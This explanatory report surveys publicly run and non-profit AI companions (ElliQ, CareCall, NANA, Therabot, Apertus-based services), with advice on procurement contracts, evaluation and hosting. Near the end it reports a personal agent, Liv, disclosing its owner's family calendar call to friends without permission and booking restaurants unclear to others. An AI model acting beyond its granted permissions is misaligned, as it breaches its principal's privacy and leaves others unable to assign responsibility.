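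Skuler says the company designed ElliQ to make clear that it is a robot and "not your friend". But in a testimonial on the company's own website, a user thanks ElliQ for being her friend and it replies, "Thank you for being my friend too." The user knows she is talking to a machine, so this is not deception in the ordinary sense, but it suggests that a buyer should listen to actual conversations before relying on a supplier's account of how its product talks.

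The same office had earlier given out more than 24,000 robotic cats and dogs, which cannot hold a conversation, and reported reduced loneliness among 70% of participants within a year. Even if the 95% for ElliQ is also a share of participants, nobody can tell without comparison groups how much of the 25-point difference comes from conversation, from who received the devices or from how the question was asked. This matters to a county choosing between the two, because ElliQ costs far more.

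New York's results show that several hundred older people accepted a talking robot and that many liked it, but not how much loneliness it relieved or whether it relieved any that would have lasted without it. A University of Texas Medical Branch study of ElliQ, which began recruiting older adults in October 2026, may provide better evidence (UTMB, 2026).

### Telephone calls in South Korea

Local governments in South Korea have bought a simpler service, CareCall, from the internet company Naver. It telephones people who live alone, and a large language model chats with them about everyday matters such as meals, sleep and health. Human staff monitor the calls. Clients need only a telephone, so nobody has to install equipment in their homes or collect it afterwards.

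*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI Leveraging Large Language Models for Public Health Intervention* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) is a study of the service based on focus groups and interviews with 34 people, including clients, the staff who monitored the calls and the developers. Some of the researchers worked for Naver. The calls reduced the staff's workload, gave them a fuller picture of each client and eased some clients' loneliness. But the developers had limited control over what the language model said, which made it hard to adapt the calls to individual clients' health needs or particular agencies' wishes. Interviews like these can show where a service fits badly with the work around it, but they cannot measure how much loneliness falls.

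Naver later gave CareCall a memory of earlier calls. In a second study, published in 2024, Jo and colleagues analysed 1,252 call logs and interviewed nine users. With memory, people disclosed more about their health and found the caller more familiar, but it also raised privacy concerns and worked less well for chronic conditions. This is a difficult trade-off for a public body, because the feature that makes a companion more pleasant to talk to also increases how much the agency and its supplier know about users.

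The main difference between CareCall and ElliQ is who decides what staff learn from the conversations. Korean agencies bought CareCall to check on people, so staff follow up on what clients say. New York bought ElliQ as a companion, and users decide what their case managers hear. Hyodol, a talking doll shaped like a small child that Korean local governments also give to older people, is closer to CareCall because it can alert care workers when it detects no movement. Both approaches can be defended, but clients should know which one they have. A client who wrongly believes that staff will hear what they say may wait for help that isn't coming, while one who doesn't realize staff will hear it may say things they would never tell a social worker.

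### What to put in the contract

Broadbent and colleagues say that Intuition Robotics agrees each programme's goals, boundaries, scale and intended outcomes with the organisation that wants to run it. Buyers can therefore ask for commitments beyond a delivery date. The company's code of ethics already contains much of what they need, but the company can change the code at any time, and it added a principle in 2026. Buyers can enforce these promises if they copy them into the contract.

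The contract should list all the data the device records, where it is stored and who may see it. Using the data for research and using it for product development should each require separate consent, and a client who refuses should not lose the robot. That would remove the mismatch between "explicit and specific permission" and a clause in the terms of service. Applications should go to the public body first, and the supplier should not be allowed to market anything to applicants, including those the scheme turns away, which would mean removing the discount code from ElliQ's eligibility page.

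The contract should also establish who responds when a client says something worrying. If nobody will, the device and its leaflet should both make that clear, and the client should have a separate alarm for falls. If the county will, the contract should specify which remarks trigger an alert, how fast it must arrive and who covers nights and weekends. ElliQ's support line, for example, closes at 5 p.m. and does not open on Saturdays. Clients should agree to any alerts before the robot arrives, because explaining them is much harder after someone has confided in it.

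The buyer should choose the evaluation questions and have someone other than the supplier or the robot ask them. Case managers could ask clients the same loneliness questions before delivery and again after six and twelve months, and ask people on the waiting list at the same times. They should also ask how often clients saw or rang somebody in the past week, which would have picked up Lipham's missed bingo night. People who return the robot must stay in the results. The supplier should hand over usage records but have no veto over publication, and no payment or renewal should depend on the number of interactions. A single county's study of a few hundred robots could easily miss a modest effect, so several buyers would do well to use the same questions and pool their results. Broadbent and colleagues found that ElliQ's programmes were hard to compare because they had not all collected the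 same data.

Software updates are easy to overlook when signing and hard to control later. Security faults need fixing quickly, so a buyer cannot sensibly freeze the software for years, but it can require notice of any change to the persona, the memory, the underlying model or the frequency of unprompted remarks, and test that change on a few robots before the rest receive it. The contract should set a maximum number of unprompted approaches a day and let each client lower that limit or switch the approaches off. It should also give the buyer's evaluator access to the settings and to test conversations, since outside researchers could not work out how ElliQ learns.

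The exit terms should cover a client who leaves, a client who dies, and a supplier that stops trading. In the first two cases, the client or a person they have named should be able to get copies of recorded memories and photographs. The supplier should then delete the data from its servers and the device by a fixed date, and confirm this in writing. Clients should choose in advance what their relatives may receive, because some will have told the robot things about those relatives. A case manager should also visit or phone when the robot is taken away, rather than leaving its removal to a courier, because the client may have considered it a friend.

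The third case happened with Jibo, a home robot that looked much like ElliQ. It appeared in 2014, won a small and devoted following, and shut down a few years later. A public buyer should require several months' notice of closure, money set aside to keep the service running for that time, and a list of functions that will still work without the company's servers. If the supplier will not agree to these terms, the county should at least have enough callers ready to telephone every client in the week the robots stop working.

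## Running a companion as a charity, university or public broadcaster

A council that cannot get these terms from a supplier could run a companion itself, or pay a charity or university to do so, but it would have few examples to copy. Most non-commercial organisations that operate a chatbot or talking character use it for a single purpose, such as teaching young people about contraception or treating depression. Two services for older people in Singapore come closest to a general companion.

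### AMI-Go and NANA in Singapore

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) created AMI-Go, originally called Ami Chat, with Lions Befrienders, a charity that runs ten centres for older people. Users speak to it instead of typing. A language model writes the replies, and a cartoon Singaporean woman delivers them in short, colloquial phrases, according to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*.

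*The reality of AI’s promise to curb older adults’ loneliness* (Mikhail, 2025) describes Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker who talks to AMI-Go at least once a week. She usually asks how she might enjoy life more, and it suggests activities such as exercising outdoors or gardening. Lam has friends and family nearby, and likes that the chatbot spares them some of the burden of keeping her company. She calls it "a bit like a replacement if friends are not available".

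The SUTD team has studied whether other older people would want to use the chatbot. In *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), 32 people talked to it for about 20 minutes and then filled in questionnaires. A larger study used a similar method with 140 people aged 60 to 89. In both, participants were keener to use the chatbot if the exchange had felt close, like talking with a friend. But among people who felt equally close to it, those who found it more human-like were less keen. Yow Wei Quin, the psychologist who leads the team, concludes that people may not want "chatbots that pretend to be people".

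If that is right, a public operator could leave out the "ums" and staged typing pauses that Character.AI uses, and older users would not miss them. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the same person reported both closeness and human-likeness after a single session, and the two impressions probably overlap a good deal. A firmer test would randomly assign users to a more or less human-like version.

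Neither study measured loneliness. Walter Boot, who studies ageing at Weill Cornell Medicine, told Mikhail that people may feel better for a while because they have been playing with enjoyable new technology, "but what happens after three months?" The team plans to follow people who use AMI-Go at home over a longer period, which would help answer this objection.

AMI-Go can seem better proven than it is because it shares a name with an older product. Wee (2026), who directs the charity Lions Befrienders, wrote *AI for an Ageing World* to nominate herself for an award. In it, she credits "AMI-Go, an AI chatbot" with improving the thinking and verbal memory of older people in a study of 105 participants, and adds that 1,000 of the charity's tablets now carry AMI. According to the university's own account (SUTD, 2023), the study tested touch-screen games, which the charity planned to install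 on the tablets. Participants who played them in two languages for two to three months improved more than those who played in one language or not at all. The results may support bilingual games, but they are not evidence about talking to a chatbot.

Lions Befrienders also runs NANA, which phones older people to chat. NANA speaks English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese, and can handle Singlish, the local form of English. By April 2026 it had talked with more than a thousand people, for an average of three minutes and 20 seconds a call, according to Lions Befrienders (2026). The charity developed it with Seasalt.ai, a US company that adapted its customer-service software. The Straits Times' *From chatting in Singlish to catching emotional cues* (2025) describes how NANA works with the charity's staff. NANA refers questions about medicine doses to a doctor. When somebody misses several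 of the daily "I'm well" check-ins on their home tablet, it rings them and alerts the local centre if they don't answer. People can also ring NANA at any hour.

The companion appeals to the charity because it has few people to make calls. According to Wee, a centre has about three staff for some 4,000 older people. If each spent three hours a day on calls as short as NANA's, with no gaps between them, they would need about 25 working days to call everybody once.

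But some of NANA's calls used to come from a person. One care worker told The Straits Times that the system saves her nearly three hours of daily calls, which lets her give more attention to residents who need extra help. This may well be an improvement for those residents. The others may now hear from software instead of her, and this is the kind of replacement a public body should worry about most. Lions Befrienders could check for it by counting the calls and visits each person receives from staff and volunteers before and after NANA starts calling them.

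Rahayu Mahzam (2026) said at the launch, in *Remarks by MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, that staff receive a summary after each call that flags anything needing follow-up. This makes NANA more like South Korea's CareCall than ElliQ, whose users decide what their case managers hear. Wee describes combining the summaries with other information the charity holds, so that staff might see in one place that a person has lost muscle, looked distressed on camera, done badly on a memory test and mentioned being lonely on the phone. This could bring help sooner, but it also gives a small charity a more intimate picture of its clients than most companies have of their customers.

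Consent will be harder to obtain in the next version of AMI. The university is developing it with Bishan Home, a charity that houses older people with intellectual disabilities. According to SUTD (2025), the software will offer residents a chatbot as a "virtual companion" and use their conversations to estimate their mental and emotional state. Some residents may struggle to understand that a friendly chatbot is assessing them, so the home will need an independent person to judge whether each resident has really agreed.

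### Advice for young people in India and southern Africa

The Population Foundation of India, a charity, launched the chatbot SnehAI in 2019 for young people with questions about sex, relationships or staying safe online. It chats in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, on WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, and uses stories, games and videos to cover subjects such as menstruation, contraception and same-sex attraction, according to Population Foundation of India's *SnehAI Aapki Dost*. The title means "SnehAI, your friend", but the service mainly provides information, and experts review its content.

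The foundation reports in *From Chat to Change* that more than 320,000 people have exchanged over 13 million messages with it, or about 40 each. Individual visits are short. WeProtect Global Alliance, which works against the sexual exploitation of children online, gives an average of 2.34 minutes "per user" across nearly 200,000 conversations. Dividing the total time by that average gives about 198,000, so the average is almost certainly per conversation. Conversations averaged six or seven messages. If that is typical, the average user has come back about half a dozen times.

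An evaluation compared SnehAI users with non-users. Among users, 74% knew about India's laws against child sexual exploitation, compared with 62% of non-users, and 62% knew where to report it, compared with 43% of non-users. The gap in knowing where to report is large enough to matter, but some of it may have existed beforehand, because young people who look for a chatbot about online safety have probably already thought about the subject.

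A charity can also have its own reasons to influence the people who confide in it. Wang, whose co-authors include foundation staff, describes SnehAI as "deliberately designed for social and behavioral changes". Most people would approve of the intended changes, but any operator, commercial or not, should tell users if its companion is designed to change what they do.

SameSame, a non-profit founded in 2021 by clinicians, designers and engineers, works with young LGBTQI+ people in South Africa and Zimbabwe. Its WhatsApp chatbot takes them through an adapted therapy course that affirms their identity, according to Benevity's *SAMESAME INC*. If they ask for more help, or appear to need it, SameSame connects them to local services, which report back on the referrals. These reports can show whether a user reached a counsellor, which few chatbot operators know. They also create a record that could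 endanger users, since Mozilla Foundation's *Creating a virtual lifeline for LGBTQI youth in Africa* notes that same-sex conduct can be punished with a year in prison in Zimbabwe.

SameSame tried to raise engagement even though it had no advertisers or subscriptions. The team did not know which content would keep users involved and improve their mental health (SameSame, 2024), so it used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices produce a chosen result. Trying to raise engagement is more defensible here than in a commercial companion, because a course has an end and people cannot benefit from lessons they abandon. But the software can only be trained on results the team can measure, and messages are far easier to count than recovery is to measure. A charity that uses this method should check regularly that the users who stay longest are also the ones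 who get better.

### Therabot and its trial

Therabot is a treatment, not a companion, but it is relevant here because it has much stronger evidence behind it than AMI-Go or NANA, and its users still grew attached to it. Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson have been developing it at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire since 2019. They trained it on dialogues between therapists and patients based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues distinguishing Therabot from commercial companions, which they say can be very engaging but have not been trained or evaluated by their makers to treat mental illness.

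The trial, published in March 2025, recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted people in the Therabot group every day to talk, and they could also start a conversation at any time. They kept the app for another four weeks without prompts.

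Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that symptoms of all three conditions studied fell significantly more among people using the Therabot chatbot than among those on a waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about eating and weight by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages measure users' total improvement, not their improvement relative to the waiting list. Depression often lifts somewhat by itself over a month or two, so Therabot's own contribution was probably smaller than 51%.

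Nearly all participants (95%) used Therabot. These users sent an average of 260 messages on 24 different days and spent 6.18 hours with it in total, or about 15 minutes per day of use. Character.AI's average user would reach that total in three days. At least one participant must have carried on after the prompts stopped, because they used Therabot on 60 days.

The main criticism is that the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. In a letter to MindSite News headed *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, a US group, objects that Therabot's developers also tested it, and compared it with doing nothing. Almost any chance to talk about one's problems might beat that. The choice of comparison matters because, in the University of British Columbia trial, a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary. The Mental Elf, a British website that appraises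 mental health research, praises the Therabot trial's statistical planning and small amount of missing data, and notes that the researchers tried to keep in touch with both groups equally. Heinz and colleagues themselves say that the next trial should compare Therabot with another activity and with the same amount of time with a human therapist.

Even so, a developer's trial with a waiting list is far better evidence than New York has for ElliQ.

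The symptom results do not apply to companions. Therabot's users were ill, and the software delivered a therapy designed for their illness. People who are isolated but healthy have no disorder for that therapy to treat, and the trial does not show that its users became less lonely or saw more of their friends.

People would probably take to other public-interest chatbots as they took to Therabot. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist, and many started conversations late at night. According to ScienceBlog, Jacobson had not expected users to treat it almost as a friend. If that happens with a course of treatment from a hospital psychiatrist and a psychologist, it can happen with a council's benefits chatbot, so an operator cannot rule out attachment by declaring that its product is not a companion.

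A public-interest companion would also need staff. Researchers stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Experts had spent years preparing Therabot for one narrow task, but it still gave replies outside that task, such as medical advice.

In August 2026, Therabot was still available only to people in research studies, and Heinz could not tell Valley News (2026) when or whether it would be released to the public. Meanwhile, anyone can download apps marketed as AI therapists that lack comparable evidence. Delaying Therabot's release protects people who would have used an unsafe version, but it doesn't help those who use the other apps while they wait.

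Therabot may not stay with a university either. Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it to market, and Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) describes work on licensing the technology to the company. SUTD likewise said in 2023 that it hoped to commercialise its AMI games. Universities are good at building and testing such software but seldom want to run a helpline for ten years. A public funder should therefore agree at the start who will operate the service after the research ends, and what that operator may charge for or change.

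### Broadcasters' talking characters

Public broadcasters have long created characters that people grow fond of, and two have made theirs interactive. Neither broadcaster built a companion, but both had to decide what a publicly funded character should be able to talk about.

The BBC announced a voice assistant with the working title Beeb in August 2019. According to Digital TV Europe's *BBC unveils plan for Alexa-rivalling Beeb voice assistant* (2019), an in-house team was building it to understand British regional accents, which existing assistants often misheard, and to run on any maker's device. *BBC Voice Assistant Beeb Launches in Beta in the UK* (2020) reported that a test version was released in June 2020, but only to British members of a Microsoft programme for testing unfinished software. Beeb was mainly for finding programmes and other BBC services.

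Beeb, the BBC's voice assistant, ran on Microsoft's technology. The BBC chose its personality and wake phrase, "OK Beeb", and connected it to the BBC's catalogue. Mukul Devichand, the BBC's head of voice and AI, told Microsoft that the BBC was "not a big tech firm" and could not afford to build all the underlying technology. A charity or council has far less money, so it should also expect to depend on a supplier and plan for the possibility that the supplier may change its product or prices.

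PBS KIDS, the children's service of US public television, kept much tighter control over its character's words. In *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science cartoon for preschool children, a rabbit called Elinor asks the viewer questions, and in the interactive version she also responds to the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, set out in 2019 to add conversation to three episodes, funded by a $300,000 grant from the National Science Foundation (UC Irvine, 2019). Each episode pauses about ten times for a question. The makers try to predict what a child might say, then write and animate a response for each kind of answer, according to *When the animated bunny in the TV show listens for kids’ answers* (ISPR, 2021). The software only has to work out which kind of answer the child gave, and a child who is stuck gets a clue.

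The idea of a character that talks with children came from research on watching television together, which found that children remember more of a programme if they talk about it with someone. Tech Brew's *How PBS is using AI to help kids learn* (2024) explains that PBS KIDS also knew small children already answer characters aloud. Several studies led by Ying Xu, now at Harvard, tested whether a responsive character would have a similar effect. Tech & Learning's *AI-Assisted Characters Help Students Learn From TV, According to Harvard-Led Research* reports that children learned the most science when they watched the PBS KIDS character Elinor and talked with her. Xu developed the conversations with PBS KIDS, so she was testing her own work, but her team registered the plan for one of the studies in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. The partners have since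 made interactive episodes of another series, *Lyla in the Loop*, and the University of Michigan announced a study of them with 200 children.

PBS KIDS and its partners decided beforehand what children were supposed to gain, and they measured that instead of viewing time. A companion's operator should do the same. Their work doesn't support giving small children an AI friend, however, because a few minutes of questions about why honey pours slowly is very different from confiding in an AI every day.

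### The price of a narrow purpose

Apart from AMI-Go, all these services are narrower than a commercial companion, and people use them far less. NANA's calls last just over three minutes and SnehAI's conversations are shorter still, whereas Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on it. SnehAI has reached about 320,000 people since 2019, while Character.AI had roughly 12 million users a month.

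A short visit can be enough for someone who only wants to know where to get contraception, but short visits are a problem for anyone hoping to draw people away from commercial companions. A woman who wants to talk at two in the morning about a quarrel with her sister will get little from a chatbot that teaches sexual health, and will go back to a commercial companion. The Singapore studies give some hope that a public companion could offer a feeling of closeness without pretending to be human, but nobody has yet shown that older people would keep using it for months.

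A narrow service is easier to make safe. PBS KIDS can check every line that Elinor might speak because somebody wrote each one. Nobody could do that for open conversation, where the number of possible replies has no limit. But an adult would soon tire of a companion with ten prepared topics. Services that generate replies can still restrict particular subjects, as NANA does with medicine doses, and test those restrictions thoroughly.

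However, much of the safety comes from people. Therabot's researchers had to step in 28 times for 106 participants, so staff running a trial with 200 similar people should expect to step in about 50 times. Lonely people who are not ill would probably need this less often, but a public operator will not know until it tries. It would be sensible to open general conversation to a small group first, record every time staff step in, and admit more people only as fast as staff can keep up.

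## Choosing the model and where it runs

Staff can step in after a bad reply only if they can see the conversation, and that depends partly on where the language model runs. An operator has four main options.

| Option | Who can read the conversations | Who can change the companion overnight | What it takes to run | Who answers if a user is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model over the internet | The operator and the supplier | Both | A developer and an account | The operator |
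| Open-weight model on rented servers | The operator, and sometimes the hosting company | The operator | Rented graphics processors and someone on call | The operator |
| Publicly built model | Whoever hosts it | Whoever hosts it | Nothing, if a public service hosts it | The operator, since the host usually disclaims responsibility |
| Model on the user's own computer | Anyone who can open the computer | The user | A powerful computer and some skill | Nobody but the user |

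Public models overlap with the other options because a council can run one on rented servers and an individual can run one at home.

### Renting a commercial model

With a commercial model, the operator writes the surrounding software and pays a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the replies. One developer can build a first version in days, and the strongest models are available only this way.

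However, the supplier receives everything the model uses to write a reply, including stored memories and the recent conversation. A client who writes only "I slept badly again" may also be sending a list of her illnesses. Suppliers often keep this data for a while to investigate misuse, and a small customer may be unable to negotiate an exemption.

This put off the founder of Agora Cosmica, a German non-profit that lets people talk with 30 historical figures. The founder, who posts as micstradev in *Show HN*, had asked a chatbot to interpret a dream from a novel as Carl Jung would. The founder liked the result but felt uneasy about sending real dreams to large companies. The non-profit has since published its code so that others can run the service themselves.

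Dartmouth College, where Therabot was developed, offers its users both arrangements. According to Dartmouth, "Local" models run on the college's own computers and messages to them never leave its systems, while "Cloud" models from companies such as OpenAI come under those companies' terms. A companion could send harmless questions to the cloud and keep intimate ones local, but a chat about recipes can turn into one about a dead husband within two messages, so it would be safer to keep everything local.

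The supplier can also alter or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An operator can ask for a fixed version and test a replacement before the supplier retires that version, but the operator cannot keep the old one running afterwards.

If a client writes that she wants to die, the supplier's safeguards may affect the reply. But the supplier usually knows only that the message came from the council's account. The council knows where she lives and can send someone, so it should treat responding as its own responsibility.

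### Running an open-weight model on rented servers

An open-weight model is a file, so the operator can run the same version for years, even if the company that trained it closes. The companion can still change suddenly if a staff member edits the persona. The operator should therefore require a second person to approve each edit, and keep old versions of the persona.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tried this in 2023 because it wanted a chatbot whose conversations no outside party could monitor. In a one-week project, staff put an open model on a server in Mozilla's existing Google Cloud account. This gave them full control but made them responsible for all the maintenance, according to Mozilla's *So you want to build your own open source ChatGPT-style chatbot…* (2023).

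Getting started has become even easier since then. Nathan Schneider, who began setting up a service called the Inference Cooperative in September 2026, had a basic imitation of ChatGPT running within a day or two. But *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (Schneider, 2026) also describes fixing "glitch after glitch" after that. An overnight outage is more serious for a companion than for a chatbot people are trying out, because the companion's users may be awake and upset at that time. The operator needs either someone on call or a contract with a company that runs open-weight models, in which case that company processes users' messages.

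Even an operator that does its own maintenance is using somebody else's machines, and their owner may be able to read what users write. An encrypted enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, largely solves this problem. The Inference Cooperative offers models in enclaves so that "even we can't read your prompts or responses" (*AI, governed together*). Storyboard18 reports a similar promise from Confer, a chatbot by a co-founder of the messaging app Signal.

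This much secrecy is hard to combine with staff support. Lions Befrienders' staff, for example, could not receive summaries of NANA's calls if only the client had access to them. One compromise, if the client agrees, is for software inside the enclave to look for signs of danger and send only an alert. The operator could not check real conversations, so it would have to use test conversations to find out in advance how many emergencies the software misses.

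For a council with staff ready to respond, an open-weight model on rented servers is probably the best of the four options. A commercial model is acceptable for a short pilot with volunteers who know where their messages go.

### What the public AI proposals would supply

Some campaigners want governments to provide the model as well. In Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes a "public option" of government-funded models that would exist alongside commercial ones, as the postal service exists alongside private couriers. To compete, companies would have to match the public model's price, quality and ethical standards. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) applies the argument to Canada and cites Switzerland as proof that it can be done.

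The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that credits Schneier and Nathan Sanders with the phrase "public AI", sets three requirements in its white paper. Everyone should be able to use the service free or at cost, the public should have ultimate control over it, and permanent funding should protect it from private takeover. Mozilla's report from the same year focused less on the state. Nik Marda of Mozilla told Tech Brew (2024) that government projects and non-profit laboratories together could become "a meaningful public counterpoint to the private AI ecosystem".

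For a companion, the most useful of these ideas is permanence, because people get attached to a particular way of talking. A public body could promise to keep an old model available after newer ones surpass it. Public computing could also spare a charity from renting processors. But none of the proposals would supply a persona, a safe place to store memories or a person to answer alerts overnight.

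Public control would also affect users only indirectly. Schneier's examples are decisions about whether to train on copyrighted works, how to allocate computing when demand exceeds supply, and how to license sensitive uses such as policing and medicine. A companion for isolated people might well count as a sensitive use, and its licence could then require the operator to have trained staff on call. That requirement would protect users more than public ownership of the model would.

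Some people will object to confiding in a government's AI. If a public model can be downloaded, a charity can run it on separate servers, so the government need not see the conversations. A chatbot that the government hosts itself lacks this separation.

### Apertus and the services that offer it

Switzerland's Apertus is the most developed public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They publish the training data and code as well as the parameters, so outsiders can check how they made it.

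About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, and the data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* This range of languages could matter more for a companion than for most software, because a lonely person may want to talk in the dialect they grew up with.

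The current version, Apertus 1.5, dates from 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it follows instructions better and handles images and audio as well as text. But Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the speech function as experimental, so a public companion for older people who prefer talking to typing would still need separate speech software.

Apertus had more than four million downloads by September 2026. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments, which is a better measure of how much it is used. For example, the canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with a version of the smaller Apertus model that a local company, Artificialy, adapted for it (EPFL, *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). A council could commission a companion in the same way, but conversation is much harder to check than translation.

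The larger Apertus model is still well behind other open-weight models of its size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best US models when it came out. This gap matters less for a companion, which needs little mathematics. But a companion does need to follow instructions, because its persona and safety limits are instructions, and it should not make things up about the user.

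The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus 1.5 on citizens' questions and found that it was better than its predecessor at following instructions and at declining to answer when it lacked information. It was still worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer to its sources. A companion with this weakness could tell a widow something false about her husband. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) also reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. A buyer could run the same test conversations through Apertus and a few other open-weight models, in its clients' languages, and have care staff rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

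The public can use Apertus free through the Public AI Inference Utility, which the US non-profit Metagov runs. The utility also offers SEA-LION, a model from Singapore. According to Public AI, more than 15,000 people used the utility in its first week. Donated computing and "advertising subsidies" support the free service, and the team planned to add paid tiers, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025). A public-interest companion must not earn more when people use it for longer, but this service could, depending on how its advertising works.

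Public AI is also a poor place to confide personal matters. Under its *Terms and Privacy*, Metagov can end the service at any time without liability, does not encrypt stored conversations and asks users, "Please don't use it for sensitive data." Metagov generally limits its liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. Unless users opt out or delete their chats, it may also give raw copies of its database, which can include their names, email addresses and conversations, to vetted academic researchers who sign confidentiality agreements. Someone who had read only Metagov's launch description, which promised not to share prompts by default, would not expect this data sharing.

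These terms are reasonable for a small research service, and franker than many. But an operator could not responsibly build a companion on it.

Metagov also sponsors Schneider's Inference Cooperative, which offers publicly developed models among others. Members pay from $5 a month and can vote on how it runs. They also meet on video calls, which Schneider writes made his lonely experiments with AI sociable. Members mostly come to discuss the technology, but a public companion could hold regular meetings for its users too.

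Current AI, a non-profit with more than $400 million in commitments from the French government, foundations and companies, wants to build a public alternative on a larger scale. Ten organisations built its first chatbot, Alpha Chat, in seven weeks, according to The Next Web's *$400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI’s ‘public option’*. Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, and EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes the chatbot as experimental. Current AI has also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. A similar device could give someone without a computer a private companion.

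South Korea will open AI for All, a free AI service for its whole population, on 15 December 2026 (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026). People will be able to reach it by messenger, phone call or text message (Nam, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, 2026). The government is supplying 512 graphics processors and will later help with running costs, but groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will operate the service (Nam, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 2026). It is therefore closer to public procurement than to a public model. Although it isn't designed as a companion, some lonely people will probably use it as one.

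### Companions that people run themselves

Many people set up a companion themselves rather than wait for a public service. SillyTavern is a free, open-source program in which users write their own characters, edit the replies and save everything as files on their own computer. It contains no language model, so users connect it to one on the same computer or to a commercial service.

Chatsune, a newer project, normally runs the model on a home computer through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models. Its Viennese developer, Chris Tidesson, writes in *Chatsune* that it is "a political product" founded on individual autonomy. It can also connect to outside companies, but only if they do not filter legal content or treat attachment to an AI as a disorder. Chatsune is still in beta, and installing it may deter many people. One reader who wanted to move a companion to it commented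 that they had no idea how to code.

Running companion software on the user's own machine does not guarantee private conversations. ClawSoul's developer advertises a companion with "no one reading your chats", but the start-up command on ClawSoul's page takes a key to OpenRouter, a service that passes messages on to model companies. The conversation therefore goes out over the internet, even though the memories may be stored on the user's machine. Users who want full privacy can test a companion by disconnecting the computer from the internet and seeing whether it still replies.

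Private companions can also involve people who never chose them. Leonardo Borges, an Australian software developer, built an agent called Liv and added it to nine group chats with friends. It ran on Anthropic's Claude, had its own phone number and talked in a style based on his. When a friend posted a photo of her baby, she was hurt that Liv didn't react. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) points out that she had agreed to have Liv in the group, but nobody had told her that a system belonging to one member would process her messages and pictures and might store them.

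Without Borges's permission, Liv also told a group about a family call in his calendar. When it booked a restaurant, the others could not tell whether he had asked for that, had given it a general instruction earlier, or knew nothing about it. If an agent like this did harm, they would not know whom to hold responsible. The study covers one developer and twelve of his friends, so it cannot show how common such problems are.

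Borges found that Claude felt like a tool in an ordinary chat window and more like a person as the persona Liv. If others react the same way, a modest public model with a good persona and memory might be enough for a companion. Choosing a weaker model would then also be a less effective way to avoid attachment.

User-run software can keep a companion robot working after its maker closes. Moxie, a talking robot for children aged about five to ten, depended on servers run by the US company that sold it, Embodied. In late 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Members of its technical team then created OpenMoxie, a program that lets families run a replacement server at home, and the company sent the robots an update so that they could connect to it.

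OpenMoxie kept some robots working, but parents had to install and run the server themselves. They also needed an OpenAI account, because OpenMoxie initially relied on OpenAI's models. The child's words still went to a company, and the parents became responsible for what the robot said back.

### What a home companion needs

A model with 32 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, is a reasonable mid-sized choice for a home companion. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it takes up 64 GB. Home users shrink such models by storing each parameter less precisely, which slightly lowers the quality of the replies. At an average of five bits per parameter, the model takes up 20 GB (32 billion × 5 ÷ 8 bytes).

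The conversation needs memory too. For every token (a word or part of one), this model stores two sets of 1,024 numbers in each of its 64 layers, at two bytes per number. That makes 2 × 1,024 × 64 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A conversation of 16,000 tokens, roughly 12,000 English words, takes about 4 GB. With another gigabyte or so of working space, the total is 25 GB.

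That is about the limit for a 24 GB graphics card, which may also have to run the screen. A 32 GB card leaves more room, as does a computer with 48 GB of memory that the processor and graphics chip share. Lita's last 20 turns and list of facts would easily fit into 16,000 tokens. At 262,144 tokens, the most that Apertus 1.5 accepts, the conversation alone would need about 69 GB on this model.

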